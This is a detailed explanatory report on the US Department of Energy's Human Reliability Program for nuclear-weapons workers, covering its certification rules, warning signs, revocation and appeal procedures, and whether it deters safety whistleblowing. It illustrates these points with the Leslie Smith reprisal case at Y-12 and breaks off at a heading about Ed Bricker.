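# The Human Reliability Program and whether its monitoring deters dissent

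## How the Human Reliability Program works

The US Department of Energy uses the Human Reliability Program (HRP) to decide whether people who work with nuclear weapons and weapons-usable material are reliable enough to continue. The program operates at the department's sites and at those of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency within the department that maintains the weapons stockpile. Most participants work for the contractors that run the laboratories and plants. Every year a supervisor, a doctor, a psychologist, a manager and a security specialist review each participant, and a doubt raised by any of them can lead to that person being taken off the job.

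Some employees have complained that managers used these evaluations against them after they raised a safety or security concern. Such complaints involve three separate questions: whether managers retaliated, whether the rules allow retaliation, and whether other employees stay silent because they fear it. The rules may allow retaliation that never happens, and even a false rumor of it can frighten employees. The same questions would arise if anyone built a similar program for the staff of AI companies.

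The text of the rules is mostly relevant to the second question. The rules are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 712, *Human Reliability Program*. Section numbers below follow the version current in July 2026.

### Who takes part

Section 712.10 lists four kinds of position that the program covers. The first gives access to Category I special nuclear material (plutonium or enriched uranium in the amounts that require the strictest protection) or responsibility for guarding or moving it. The second involves nuclear explosive duties, meaning work with the weapons themselves or with selected components. The third gives access to information about weak points in the systems that protect shipments. The fourth is any other position a site nominates because its holder could significantly affect national security or cause "unacceptable damage", which includes a detonation, the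 diversion of Category I material and a serious interruption of weapons work. Senior officials approve or refuse these nominations. Before nominating a position, the site must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would remove the need to include it in the program, and must adopt those controls if they are practicable.

Head counts are scarce, and the clearest figures come from estimates the Department of Energy prepares when it renews permission to use the program's forms. In its *Human Reliabilty Program Burden Hours Report*, the department estimated that 11,500 people would need the yearly certification form in fiscal 2006 and 10,340 in fiscal 2009. Its later *Supporting Statement for the Human Reliability Program* lists 41,365 forms a year at about four per person, or some 10,300 contractor employees. That count appears to leave out federal employees, who make up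 5 to 10 percent of participants, so the program's total is roughly 11,000 people.

### Two older programs and a rewrite

The Human Reliability Program's practices predate the program itself. In 1989 the Department of Energy set up the Personnel Security Assurance Program (PSAP) for people with access to special nuclear material or some other means of doing grave damage to national security. In 1998 it codified in regulation the Personnel Assurance Program (PAP), a set of long-established procedures for certifying people who did hands-on work with nuclear explosives. PSAP was a security program and PAP an explosive-safety program, but by then they used many of the same evaluations. The department proposed merging them in *Human Reliability Program* (2002). Officials argued that they could not justify the cost of running both, and acknowledged that PSAP staff would face more stringent medical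 assessments.

The department received 212 written comments on the proposed rule and heard 41 more at hearings in Albuquerque, Livermore, Amarillo and Oak Ridge. It answered them in the final rule, the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), which took effect that April. Everyone in the merged program now faced random alcohol tests and the psychological evaluation that only PAP staff had undergone before. One commenter called the medical evaluation a "fishing expedition". The department replied that examiners work from an analysis of the person's job, so a clinically insignificant finding would not become an issue. Several commenters took HRP for a fitness-for-duty program and wanted its demands graded to each job. The department answered that it was instead a security and safety program with some aspects of fitness for duty. Evaluation in a security program covers what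 a person might do as well as whether they can do the work.

The 2018 rewrite drew far less attention. Three individuals and one entity commented before it took effect that July, according to *Department of Energy* (2018), a procedural review by GAO, Congress's audit office. But the rewrite changed more for employees in trouble than the merger had. In *Human Reliability Program* (2017), the Department of Energy proposed setting a standard of proof for hearings, which the old rule lacked, and adding a catch-all to the list of warning signs. HRP officials would also be free to weigh security concerns that readers of the old rule might have thought belonged only to the clearance system. Changes since then have been small. Technical amendments by the Department of Energy (2023) mainly updated office titles. The department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made Part 712 expire unless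 officials renewed it, but the department withdrew that rule in July 2026 in favor of ordinary rulemaking, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

### Certification and the Q clearance

HRP certification is separate from a security clearance. Every participant must hold a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's authorization for access to nuclear weapons secrets and special nuclear material, but a person can hold one without being in HRP. A different rule, Part 710, governs clearances. The department explained in 2017 that officials applying Part 710 may not consider what a person's job involves, whereas HRP officials treat the job as an important factor and can act on safety problems that have no bearing on a clearance.

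Under § 712.16(c), HRP officials can take up a security concern again even after the clearance system has resolved it in the employee's favor. But when the department suspends an employee's clearance, temporary removal from HRP duties follows automatically.

### The yearly cycle

Certifications must be no more than twelve months apart. The cycle has four parts, and the official who runs each part signs the same form, the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program (HRP) Certification* (2025).

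The supervisory review comes first on the form. Part 712 requires supervisors to judge from personal knowledge whether the employee can do HRP work reliably and safely. The supervisor affirms having reviewed all available information and having "no reason to believe" that the person may be a security or safety concern. A supervisor who cannot affirm that leaves the line blank and attaches a signed explanation. The standard is demanding because it covers any reason for concern, and a supervisor who has quarreled with a subordinate all year may honestly hesitate to affirm it.

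For the medical assessment, a Designated Physician examines the employee with help from a Designated Psychologist, the clinical psychologist approved to judge fitness for HRP duties. Neither may proceed until the employer has given both of them an analysis of the employee's job tasks. The psychologist, or a colleague under supervision, interviews the employee every year and can adapt the questions to the employee's answers. Every third year the employee also takes a written psychological test. The site's medical director can order further evaluations to resolve a concern, and management can refer someone for an evaluation at any time. Part 712 sets no threshold for management referrals.

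The psychologist may give the psychological results only to the Designated Physician or the medical director, and keeps the psychological record apart from the rest of the medical file. Management receives the medical director's recommendation rather than the results. However, participants also sign a consent form. The Department of Energy's *Authorization and Consent to Release Human Reliability Program (HRP) Records* (2025) allows company management or department officials to see records if they have a legitimate need for them in the certification process.

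The management evaluation combines the supervisor's review, the medical findings and the test results. An "HRP management official", who may be designated by the contractor, carries it out. Employees take at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test every twelve months, and must appear within two hours of notice. Anyone with a breath alcohol reading of 0.02 percent is sent home for 24 hours. Managers can also order a test on reasonable suspicion, but only if two or more officials agree that it is appropriate. A commenter asked why one official was not enough, as under the Department of Transportation's rules. The Department of Energy replied in 2004 that requiring two gave more protection to management and "even more importantly, to the individual". Hardly anything else in Part 712 requires a second official to agree at the outset.

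The security review is the last step. A personnel security specialist reviews the employee's security file and can recommend certification, send the case back for more information, or refer it to the clearance process under Part 710. Congress also requires employees in certain positions to complete a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph. Scientists have long disputed the accuracy of polygraphs.

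### What participants must report

Between reviews, the program relies on what people report. Participants must immediately report any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment, and must also report anything in their own behavior that might affect their work. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they see the site's medical staff in person before returning to normal duties. In 2004, the department tried to keep medication reporting reasonable by saying that participants should use common sense and did not need to report, for example, a medicated shampoo.

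Participants must also report each other. The duty covers any "observed or reported behavior" of another participant that could indicate a reliability concern, so it includes behavior they only hear about secondhand. One commenter objected to informing on a colleague for buying or drinking alcohol. The department answered that participants did not have to report buying or drinking alcohol in itself, but did have to report drinking that looked chronic and excessive, and would have to judge that for themselves.

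In the Department of Energy's *Acknowledgment and Agreement to Participate in the Human Reliability Program (HRP)* (2025), each participant agrees to submit to every component of the program and to "cooperate fully" with the contractor or the department. Under Section 712.25, officials can revoke certification for failure to cooperate. An employee whose certification is revoked on this ground can ask the site's Manager to reconsider but has no right to a hearing. If an employee believes a manager ordered a psychological evaluation in bad faith and refuses to answer questions, the refusal may become the ground for revocation, and the dispute about the manager's motive may never reach a judge.

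### The warning signs

Section 712.13(c) lists thirteen types of behavior and conditions that supervisors must report. The same list governs removal and revocation, so it is the closest the program comes to defining unreliability. The last column of the table is an interpretation of how each item might apply to someone who has objected to something at work.

| Sign, in paraphrase | Kind | Could it describe a person who objects? |
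|---|---|---|
| 1. Psychological or physical disorder that impairs work | Clinical | Only with a finding of impairment |
| 2. Conduct that leads to arrest, conviction or criminal referral | Legal | Yes, if officials treat a disclosure as a leak |
| 3. Signs of deceit or delinquency | Character | Yes, if managers dispute the truth of a report |
| 4. Attempts or threats to destroy property or life | Conduct | No |
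| 5. Suicidal tendencies or a suicide attempt | Clinical | No |
| 6. Illegal drug use or abuse of legal substances | Clinical, testable | No |
| 7. Alcohol use disorder | Clinical | No |
| 8. Repeated financial irresponsibility | Conduct | No |
| 9. Irresponsibility in assigned duties | Work | Yes, after a refusal to do a task |
| 10. Inability to handle stress, or looking unusually stressed | Impression | Yes |
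| 11. Ignoring directives, hostility, uncontrolled anger, breaches of procedure, absenteeism | Work, temper | Yes |
| 12. Marked change in behavior, moodiness, depression, loss of emotional control | Partly clinical | Yes |
| 13. Unusual conduct or circumstances that tend to show unreliability | Catch-all | Yes |

A clinician or a laboratory can check the disorders, the drug use and the drinking, but the eleventh sign is different. It groups violations of safety procedure with "hostility or aggression toward fellow workers or authority". A technician who refuses to start a job because she thinks it is dangerous has failed to comply with a work directive, and if she argues heatedly with her supervisor about it, the supervisor could choose to record that as hostility to authority. The tenth sign requires only the appearance of unusual stress, and fighting with one's employer is visibly stressful.

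The 2018 rewrite introduced the phrase "any unusual conduct," but the department had pointed to similar words in its clearance rules in 2004, when a commenter asked how medical staff would recognize a security concern. That year, officials also refused to narrow the program's purpose clause from "any other condition or circumstance" to personality and behavioral tendencies, because the wider wording allowed a broader assessment. When asked to add workplace incidents that lead to discipline, they answered that the existing examples already covered them. A reprimand for insubordination could therefore become a reliability concern without any further offense.

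Part 712 also gives a conscientious official grounds to turn down a complaint about a troublesome colleague. It defines reliability as the ability to adhere to security and safety rules, and by that definition a technician who stops work over a broken safety rule is behaving reliably. The thirteenth sign applies only to conduct that tends to show the person is not reliable, which criticism alone does not. The yearly training must also teach people to recognize and report safety and security concerns. But Part 712 does not require officials to turn down such complaints, because it never states that a good-faith report of danger cannot count as a warning sign.

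### How a person loses certification

If the supervisor of an HRP-certified employee reasonably believes, based on the warning signs, that the employee is not reliable, the supervisor must take that person off HRP duties immediately. The supervisor then has the site deny the employee access to the areas that hold the material, even under escort, and tells the HRP management official within 24 hours. The management official can also begin a removal after finding a concern in the yearly evaluation or on a recommendation from the medical staff.

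The 24-hour notice does not go to the employee. Before 2018, the supervisor had to notify the employee as well, but under the present rule the management official does so, in writing, within five business days of placing the person on temporary removal. Under Part 712, temporary removal is an interim, precautionary step that implies no finding of unfitness and does not "in itself" justify cutting the person's pay or benefits or changing the terms of the job. The rule does not guarantee that the person will return, and the 2018 rewrite removed a requirement that supervisors find them other work in the meantime.

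The management official then looks into the circumstances. If the employee still meets the requirements, the official orders reinstatement and explains the reasons and the facts behind them in writing. If not, the official writes a case chronology, a record of the actions that support revocation, and sends it to the HRP certifying official. The certifying official can reinstate the employee, prolong the removal until the employee completes a step such as treatment, or recommend revocation to the Manager, the senior federal line manager at the site. Part 712 sets no deadline for any of these officials. An employee may wait months for a decision and has no right to a hearing before a revocation.

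When the Manager decides to revoke, the management official prepares an evaluative report setting out the grounds, and government lawyers check that it is legally sufficient. The Manager sends the report to the employee with a letter giving the reasons, but may withhold parts that are exempt under privacy or freedom-of-information law. The employee then has 20 working days to ask either the same Manager to reconsider, in which case the Manager's second answer is final, or the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) for a hearing. If the employee does neither, the revocation stands.

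The hearing resembles a trial in many respects. An Administrative Judge presides, witnesses testify under oath, and the employee may bring a lawyer at their own expense, call witnesses and cross-examine those who gave statements, as far as national security permits. The judge can issue subpoenas. A lawyer for the department must help bring out facts both for and against the employee. The judge then writes a decision with findings and reasons. Since 2018, that decision has been binding unless one side appeals. Under the earlier rule, the hearing officer could only make a recommendation. Either side has 20 working days to seek review by the responsible Under Secretary, who considers only the hearing record and has no deadline. Courts offer little review after that.

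Despite these rights, the employee is in a weak position. Under § 712.22 the employee must show that the revocation was "clearly erroneous" or that extraordinary circumstances warrant recertification. Any doubt is resolved in favor of national security or safety. The judge will not consider evidence that the person has reformed or recovered since the Manager's decision, such as a year of sobriety. In 2017 the Department of Energy called this standard more burdensome than the one in clearance hearings and said an employee must point to a clear factual error or a truly extraordinary circumstance.

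A standard based on factual error is poorly suited to complaints of reprisal. Suppose an engineer shouts at her supervisor about an unsafe procedure, and the supervisor, who already wanted her gone, removes her for hostility. Because she did shout, she has no factual error to correct and must argue instead that the supervisor's motive is an extraordinary circumstance. Part 712 does not define that phrase, so the judge must decide whether the motive qualifies.

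### The case for strictness

The Human Reliability Program (HRP) is meant for insiders who are already past the fences and guards. Its rules define access as being close enough to a weapon or Category I material to steal it, tamper with it or damage it "in spite of any controls". The Department of Energy listed what such a person could do while misusing alcohol: cause an accidental or unauthorized detonation, misuse deadly force while guarding a shipment, set off an accidental nuclear chain reaction, or mishandle secrets. One such event could do more harm than a great many unfair removals.

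The best argument for resolving doubt against the individual is that leaving an unreliable person on duty could kill thousands. Criminal law prefers to let a guilty person go because the state can take away liberty and the harm from one wrong acquittal is usually limited. HRP, at least in form, takes away only a duty. The argument also supports acting on vague warning signs. By the time a clinician can name a disorder or the police have made an arrest, it may be too late for prevention, and a colleague's sense that someone has changed may be the only early notice. A list confined to proven misconduct would miss people who are quietly becoming unstable. Officials would also find it hard to run the program if they had to set aside their doubts about anyone who had recently filed a complaint, since an unstable employee can file one too.

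It is harder to say how well the program works. The department cited published research to support alcohol testing, including evidence of some impairment at a concentration as low as 0.02 percent, but it gave reasons and no studies for the supervisory review and the psychological interview. One commenter observed that a site could perform every required task and still miss a dangerous person, and the department agreed. When asked how it would measure effectiveness, the department named site evaluations and continuous monitoring of the program's elements. GAO noted that the 2018 rule came without a cost-benefit analysis, so nobody in that rulemaking quantified the harm from wrongly removing someone, or from a hazard going unreported because someone feared wrongful removal.

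That second drawback is also a security concern. Strictness helps only as long as workers keep reporting problems, and frightened workers may hide a faulty procedure or a colleague's drinking.

### Disclosures, leaks and the missing clause

Part 712 does not address reprisal, which it leaves to other law. It does not forbid a supervisor from using the program against someone who has reported a danger, require medical staff to ask whether a referral followed a complaint, or require the judge to examine an official's motive. It does not authorize reprisal either, and an official who removes an employee must still rely on one of the warning signs.

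The main protection for contractor employees is Part 708. Morgan Lewis' *DOE Finalizes Revisions to Part 708 Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019) explains that the department modeled it on the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. OHA administers Part 708 and also hears HRP cases. An HRP judge decides whether the revocation was clearly wrong, whereas a Part 708 case concerns whether the employer punished someone for a disclosure and has its own burdens of proof, so a person could in principle win one and lose the other.

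Part 708 helps only someone who has made a protected disclosure, which is a report of danger, lawbreaking or abuse for which the law forbids reprisal. An unauthorized release of classified information does not qualify, even if it reveals danger or wrongdoing. For example, a guard who learns that an alarm on a storage vault fails every few nights can lawfully tell a supervisor or the department's inspector general, even if the details are classified, as long as the recipient is cleared and entitled to hear them. Giving the same details to a reporter is a leak. Leaks are a legitimate concern for the program, and removing the leaker would not count as reprisal in the sense used here.

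In practice, a manager who hears only that an employee has been "talking to people in Washington" may not know whether that means a congressional oversight committee or a newspaper. The warning signs don't help the manager tell the two apart, and the instruction to resolve doubt against the individual favors removing the employee before finding out.

### Three routes to silence

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful disclosures because they fear the consequences, even if no one is punished. A program like HRP could cause one in three ways, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

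The plainest way the program could deter dissent is through evaluations used as reprisal. A supervisor who resents an employee for reporting a hazard could withhold the yearly signature, order a removal or send the employee to the psychologist. The rules make this possible because a single supervisor can start the process and several of the signs supervisors look for are subjective. To establish reprisal in a particular case, an investigator has to examine what the supervisor knew, when the removal came, and how the site treated people who behaved the same way but had reported nothing. Timing alone is not enough evidence, because someone may report a hazard and really be drinking too much in the same month.

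Employees may keep quiet because they fear consequences, even if no one intends to punish them. A technician who notices a problem might leave it for someone else to raise because her boss signs a form about her every year. The duty to report one's own treatment may add to the pressure. An employee worn down by a dispute with management might want to see a counselor, but if the visits amount to treatment for a mental condition, she must tell the medical staff immediately. Case files don't record concerns that employees never raise. Surveys can detect this kind of fear, but to attribute it to HRP, researchers would want to compare participants with people who do similar work outside the program, since employees in many workplaces are afraid to cross their managers.

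In the remaining route, the employee speaks up, but the listeners treat the disclosure as a symptom. A report that sounds obsessive, or arrives for the fourth time in an angry email, can look like evidence about its author's mental state. Once the author is under psychological evaluation, a manager may believe the matter is being handled while the vault alarm keeps failing. Everyone involved may be acting in good faith. A reviewer should check whether anyone competent investigated the hazard on its merits, and whether they did so before or after the psychologist gave an opinion.

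## Leslie Smith at the Y-12 weapons plant

Leslie Smith supervised a crew at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where contract workers assemble, take apart and inspect parts of nuclear weapons. In 2018 she reported three hazards to her manager. In January 2019 the same manager wrote a harsh HRP checklist about her, and that September the company fired her over a racial slur that she denied using. She complained of reprisal under Part 708 and lost. *In the Matter of Leslie Smith* (Fine, 2021) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Steven Fine, the OHA judge in the case, heard seventeen witnesses over three days, including the plant's lead clinical psychologist.

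### Three hazards and a checklist

Smith started at Y-12 in 2007. Consolidated Nuclear Security (CNS), the contractor that runs the plant, promoted her to supervisor in 2017. Her crew of union laborers moved material to and from the assembly areas.

On April 26, 2018, several of Smith's crew were out sick. Her manager, Eddie Price, did not tell her that he had asked another supervisor's crew to do the daily perimeter check, a walk around the building to look for signs that someone is trying to divert highly enriched uranium. Smith then learned that the other supervisor had put one of her workers on a glovebox without a briefing. A glovebox is a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves, and this one kept beryllium, a toxic metal, out of the air. Smith had recently taken the same worker off glovebox duty because of problems with his work.

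Smith walked into a meeting Price was having with federal safety and weapons officials and insisted on speaking to him. According to CNS's personnel records, she was agitated, and was so loud in the hallway that the person running the meeting came out and asked them to move. Price and his director, Abe Mathews, at first decided on informal coaching. The company's labor relations office recommended something stronger, and on May 3 Price gave her a formal oral reprimand.

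In September Smith told Price that a shipping container had arrived with fissile and non-fissile material mixed together and no proper inventory. Fissile atoms split easily, so thieves might want the material and workers need to know when they are handling it. On December 4 she told him that her team had found a forklift with its kill switch taped down. She believed another crew had done it to keep a faulty machine running. Price agreed that he had received both reports but testified that he had not seen the container as an immediate safety or security concern.

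He completed the checklist for her supervisory review 29 days after the forklift report. He marked that she was often the center of conflict, often poor at controlling her anger, and sometimes verbally or physically abusive, and that coworkers had expressed concerns about her. In the comments, he wrote that she had faced discipline "again this year for her anger" and once for a security incident, and that she jumped to conclusions and blamed others.

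The May reprimand is the only discipline for anger that Fine describes. The company's evidence of Smith's bad temper therefore came from the same conversation in which she reported a dangerous job. Under Part 712, such anger is a warning sign, whatever provoked it.

### The psychologist's two recommendations

An HRP psychologist began Smith's yearly evaluation. When Smith learned that the decision was delayed, she raised concerns, and the lead psychologist, William Conklin, took over. Smith testified that when they met, Conklin called the checklist the worst he had ever seen and said it looked "targeted". Conklin denied saying this. On March 19, 2019, he emailed her that he had recommended her recertification.

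The next day Smith complained to CNS's ethics and employee concerns office that her managers had punished her for raising safety and security problems. Leslie Daugherty, a compliance specialist there, interviewed fifteen people, including Conklin. Conklin said that Price's earlier checklists had been "critical but constructive" and that the new one was "unusually critical", but he considered it factual and did not think it was retaliatory. Daugherty found some support for Smith's complaints about Mathews's management style but none for her claims of reprisal.

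In June coworkers began taking complaints about Smith to Conklin. A laborer emailed to complain about how Smith treated him. Then a supervisor from outside her chain of command reported four incidents, including the use of a racial slur. Conklin asked that supervisor for possible witnesses and interviewed seven coworkers. All seven called Smith difficult to work with, and three thought she discriminated against African Americans. One of them, a fellow team manager, said he had heard her use the slur about the Black man who had just taken over Price's job. Smith had applied for that job but had not been interviewed.

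On July 8 Conklin recommended removing Smith temporarily. Over the next two days she told him that the story was a vicious rumor, and that her coworkers did not respect women and resented her for holding them accountable. After meeting with the Employee Issues Panel and consulting the HRP certifying official, Conklin recommended reinstatement on July 11. He found the allegations troubling but had no corroboration for the worst of them, and the certifying official agreed that they did not justify revocation.

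That outcome was more generous than the rules required. Part 712 requires officials to resolve any doubt against the employee, and Conklin had many doubts after seven unflattering interviews. He wrote that he still hoped to help her resolve conflicts better.

### The second investigation

While Smith was off HRP duties, the laborer who had emailed Conklin took his complaint to Daugherty. Angela Miller, a labor relations specialist, joined the inquiry because it would involve union members. Daugherty noted on July 10 that Miller wanted to attend the interviews because of information she had received about "other issues" involving Smith. Fine did not say where that information came from.

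The two investigators interviewed the fellow team manager on July 16. He repeated his account and gave them an email he had sent from his work account to his personal one, dated the day of the alleged remark in May. His officemate, who had been in the room, did not remember hearing a slur but said he would take his colleague's word for it. Two days later an assembly supervisor said that Smith had made almost the same remark to him that morning. Conklin had never interviewed him. About a week earlier the assembly supervisor had come across a handwritten note of the team manager's story, so he knew of the allegation before he gave his own account.

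CNS put Smith on paid leave on July 19. She asked the investigators to speak to four African Americans, and they interviewed the three who worked for the company. Two said they had never seen her behave badly. The third described an old email in which Smith wrote that "some BLACK girl" had run into her daughter at soccer. Diane Grooms, the company's head of human resources, read Miller's summary and decided to dismiss Smith. CNS fired her on September 12, 2019.

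### Who had to prove what

Under Part 708, the employee must first prove that she engaged in protected conduct and that this conduct was a contributing factor in what the employer did to her. She must prove both by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. If she succeeds, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. Fine explained that this standard requires showing that the conclusion is highly probable, a heavier burden than a preponderance but lighter than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

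Employers have tried to make the first stage harder for employees. Part 708 elsewhere defines retaliation to cover only acts that would not have happened "but for" the protected conduct, and one contractor argued that employees should have to prove this. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (2026) rejected the argument and kept the easier test, citing Smith's case among its precedents.

Smith listed eleven disclosures. Fine dismissed two before the hearing and accepted five instances as protected.

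| Protected conduct | Time before the firing | Why it did or did not count as a contributing factor |
|---|---|---|
| Glovebox work without a briefing, April 2018 | More than 16 months | Too long ago |
| Mixed fissile and non-fissile material, September 2018 | Five days short of a year | Too long ago |
| Forklift kill switch, December 2018 | Nine months | Recent enough, but Smith could not show that anyone behind the firing knew |
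| Complaint of reprisal to Daugherty, March 2019 | Just under six months | Counted, because Daugherty knew and helped produce the case for dismissal |
| Second labeling problem, April 2019 | Five months | Recent enough, but Smith could not show that anyone behind the firing knew |

Some of the rejected disclosures are awkward for Smith, who reported hazards herself. In June 2019 one of her crew noticed an anomaly during the perimeter check and reported it to the shift manager and another supervisor. Smith called this insubordination because he had not come to her, but several CNS witnesses said he was right to tell the first supervisor he could find.

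Fine found too little proof that Smith's remarks to Conklin, the psychologist, were protected disclosures, though he did not rule that a psychologist can never receive one. Smith testified that she had told Conklin in March that Price was retaliating against her, but she could not recall her words, and Conklin did not remember her making the claim. In July she told him that she felt targeted, which Fine found too vague. Daugherty could not remember Smith alleging reprisal either, but Smith had made that complaint in writing, and Daugherty's own summary recorded it. Smith gained a good deal of legal protection by writing to the ethics office, which she did a day after Conklin recommended her recertification.

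Fine found no direct evidence linking any of the five to the firing, but he inferred a link from timing and knowledge, as OHA's earlier decisions allow. Grooms knew nothing of Smith's disclosures, but she had relied on an investigation in which Daugherty, who knew about the March complaint, played a central part. Fine therefore found that protected conduct "contributed" to the dismissal, but he did not find that anyone at CNS had wanted to punish Smith for it.

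This reasoning got Smith past the first stage but hurt her at the second. To decide whether CNS would have fired her anyway, Fine weighed three factors that federal courts use in whistleblower cases, which are the strength of the employer's reason, the strength of any motive to retaliate, and how the employer treated similar people. Since Daugherty was the link, Fine considered whether Daugherty had a motive to retaliate and found none, and Smith could not suggest one. Price, who had received the hazard reports and had the most obvious reason to resent them, does not appear among the people Grooms consulted, so his feelings about Smith did not affect the result.

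Fine admitted to doubts about both accusers when he considered the employer's reason for the dismissal. The team manager had made much of Smith's white outfit on the day of the alleged remark, but Fine found the clothes unremarkable in a photograph. He also doubted Smith's credibility. It mattered more to him that nobody at CNS who worked on the dismissal seemed to share his doubts about the accusers, and that any human resources professional would have been expected to act on the information Grooms had. He made no separate finding that Smith had used the slur, though his conclusion refers to "her use of a racial slur" as if he had.

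CNS also showed that it had fired three other people for using the same word, and had fired four employees based on coworkers' allegations that the employees denied. Smith pointed to an employee who kept a job at Y-12 in 2012 after circulating an email full of slurs, but a previous contractor had made that decision. Fine found that all three factors strongly favored CNS and denied the complaint.

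Judging the employer by what its officials believed is reasonable up to a point, since a company cannot hold a trial before every dismissal. But under this standard, if a coworker who resented someone's safety reports invented an accusation, the employer would win as long as human resources believed it. Fine noted that the team manager's allegation could itself have been an act of reprisal, but Smith had attributed it to jealousy, and Fine found no evidence that either accuser knew of her protected disclosures.

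Smith appealed, and the director of the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) denied the appeal that April (*In the Matter of Leslie Smith*, 2021). Smith argued that Conklin's failure to corroborate the slur cleared her. The director answered that Conklin's inquiry was inconclusive because the company's investigators had later obtained the assembly supervisor's account. Smith also called the three factors speculative, and the director replied that OHA properly takes them from case law. Smith then had 30 days to petition the Secretary of Energy, but she does not appear to have filed a petition or a lawsuit.

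### Ninety days

Smith originally alleged five acts of reprisal. The hearing dealt only with the firing because Fine had dismissed the other four as untimely on October 22, 2020. His final decision does not name them. OHA seems not to have published the October order. It is missing from the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Whistleblower Cases*, a running list archived that December, and from the same office's *Summary of Decisions* (2020) for that week. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the HRP review was among the four. The checklist, the lost promotion, the July removal and the paid leave would make four, but that is a guess.

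A claim over the review would almost certainly have been rejected as late. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee Complaint Resolution Process* requires an employee to file within 90 days of learning of the reprisal. Smith filed on November 20, 2019, so a claim over anything she knew about before August 22 was late unless something had paused the 90-day period or an official accepted a good reason for the delay. By her own account, she knew about the checklist by mid-March. She knew about her removal from HRP duties by early July.

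An internal grievance pauses the filing deadline for up to 150 days. Smith's complaint to the ethics office probably did not qualify, because the director of the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals held in *In the Matter of Lee Anne Champion* (2020) that going to an employee concerns office does not extend the deadline, even if the office investigates. Even if her complaint had qualified for the full 150 days, the filing period would have resumed on August 17 and ended by November 15 at the latest, and her challenge to the checklist would still have been at least five days late.

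This is in some tension with Fine's own reasoning. He treated the March complaint as protected partly because he saw it as Smith's first step toward a Part 708 case, yet under the *Champion* ruling it would not have been close enough to the legal process to pause the time limit.

A 90-day filing limit fits the HRP cycle badly. When Smith's window for contesting the checklist closed in June, the psychologist had already recommended her recertification and she was still in her job. She had little to gain from a formal case against her employer, and she could not have filed one anonymously under Part 708, because the employer receives a copy of every complaint with the employee's name on it. By the time she lost her job, she could use the checklist only as background.

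An employee who files early also risks having the complaint rejected because the harm is not yet serious enough. In the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' (OHA) *In the Matter of Michelle B. Bryant*, an official had rejected some of the allegations as too old and the rest because they did not amount to a dismissal, a demotion or something similar. OHA granted Bryant's appeal because it was unclear whether she had been given a chance to respond on the question of lateness. But an employee who received a scathing checklist and was then recertified could easily face the second objection.

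Smith's loss of four claims out of five was not unusual. Billy Joe Baptist lost five of six before the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, or OHA (*Decision and Order of the Department of Energy*, 2009). OHA also dismissed five alleged reprisals against John Smallman as untimely and would not let him pursue a claim of retaliation through a hostile work environment (*In the Matter of John Smallman*, 2018).

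Short deadlines help get testimony while witnesses still remember events, as Smith's hearing illustrates. By late 2020 Smith could not say exactly what she had told Conklin in March 2019, Conklin could not remember her alleging reprisal, and Daugherty had forgotten an allegation recorded in her own file.

### Was the checklist reprisal?

The hearing considered only the firing as an act of reprisal, so Fine never ruled on Price's motive for writing the checklist. The evidence he collected on that motive is mixed.

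The timing is suspicious. Price had received all three hazard reports, the last less than a month before, and even Conklin thought this checklist was markedly different from the earlier ones. Price was also about to move to another job at the plant. He may therefore have had no reason to bother with a subordinate, or he may have seen a last opportunity to retaliate.

On the other hand, it would be hard to argue that Price made up Smith's temper. Price had criticized her in earlier years, and the previous yearly checklist probably came before the first of the 2018 reports. Someone else saw or at least heard the scene in the hallway. Months later, seven coworkers described her to Conklin in similar terms, though he had found them through a list from the man who reported her.

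Even if the checklist was factual, as Conklin believed, it could still have been retaliation, because a manager can retaliate with true statements. Judging that requires knowing whether Price overlooked the same temper in supervisors who had reported nothing, and neither OHA decision mentions his checklists for anyone else. Daugherty's finding of no reprisal deserves some weight, but she worked for the company that Smith was accusing.

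It is more certain that Smith did not lose her job because of the HRP evaluation. The HRP psychologist twice had grounds to recommend against her and sided with her both times. CNS fired her through its ordinary disciplinary process, on evidence that included a witness the psychologist had not interviewed. The record does not prove that managers used HRP to remove a whistleblower, or that the checklist was fair.

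### What the psychologist could pass on

Conklin spoke about Smith to several people outside the medical staff. The confidentiality rule, § 712.33(a) of the Code of Federal Regulations, restricts evaluation results to two doctors, the Designated Physician and the site's medical director. A separate section places the same restriction on the psychologist's notes of conversations.

His interview with Daugherty is the hardest to classify. Most of what he told her concerned Price's checklist, which is a management document, and Smith's own complaint had put her HRP review in dispute. But he also said that Smith had "some rough edges" and should treat the episode as a chance to improve. That may have been a casual impression, or it may have come from his evaluation of her. The consent form that HRP participants sign covers the certification process, which does not obviously include an ethics inquiry.

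Neither OHA decision describes who sat on the Employee Issues Panel or what Conklin told them. If he passed on only what coworkers had alleged, he was sharing information from a workplace inquiry. If he passed on what he had concluded from interviewing Smith, and the panel included people other than the two doctors, that would be hard to reconcile with the wording of § 712.33(a). His talk with the HRP certifying official is less of a problem, because Part 712 provides for the psychologist's recommendations on removal and reinstatement to reach HRP officials. Fine did not discuss confidentiality, and neither decision establishes a breach.

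The widest disclosure came from the case itself. Conklin's July reports on Smith became an exhibit at the hearing, and Fine quoted from them in a decision that OHA published under Smith's full name. By contrast, OHA calls the person only "an Individual" in its summaries of security clearance cases. An employee who challenges an HRP evaluation under Part 708 risks having the psychologist's opinion of her published on a government website.

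## Other complaints at nuclear weapons sites

The clearest case of a weapons contractor misusing a psychological evaluation predates HRP. In October 1986 Rockwell International, which then ran the Hanford plutonium complex in Washington State, ordered a worker named Ed Bricker to see a company psychologist. A Labor Department investigation later found the order unjustified. Four other workers at military nuclear sites gave similar accounts between 1989 and 1990, but no official finding appears to confirm or reject any of them. No published decision on an HRP revocation seems to address a claim of reprisal.

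### Ed Bricker and the "Mole" operation

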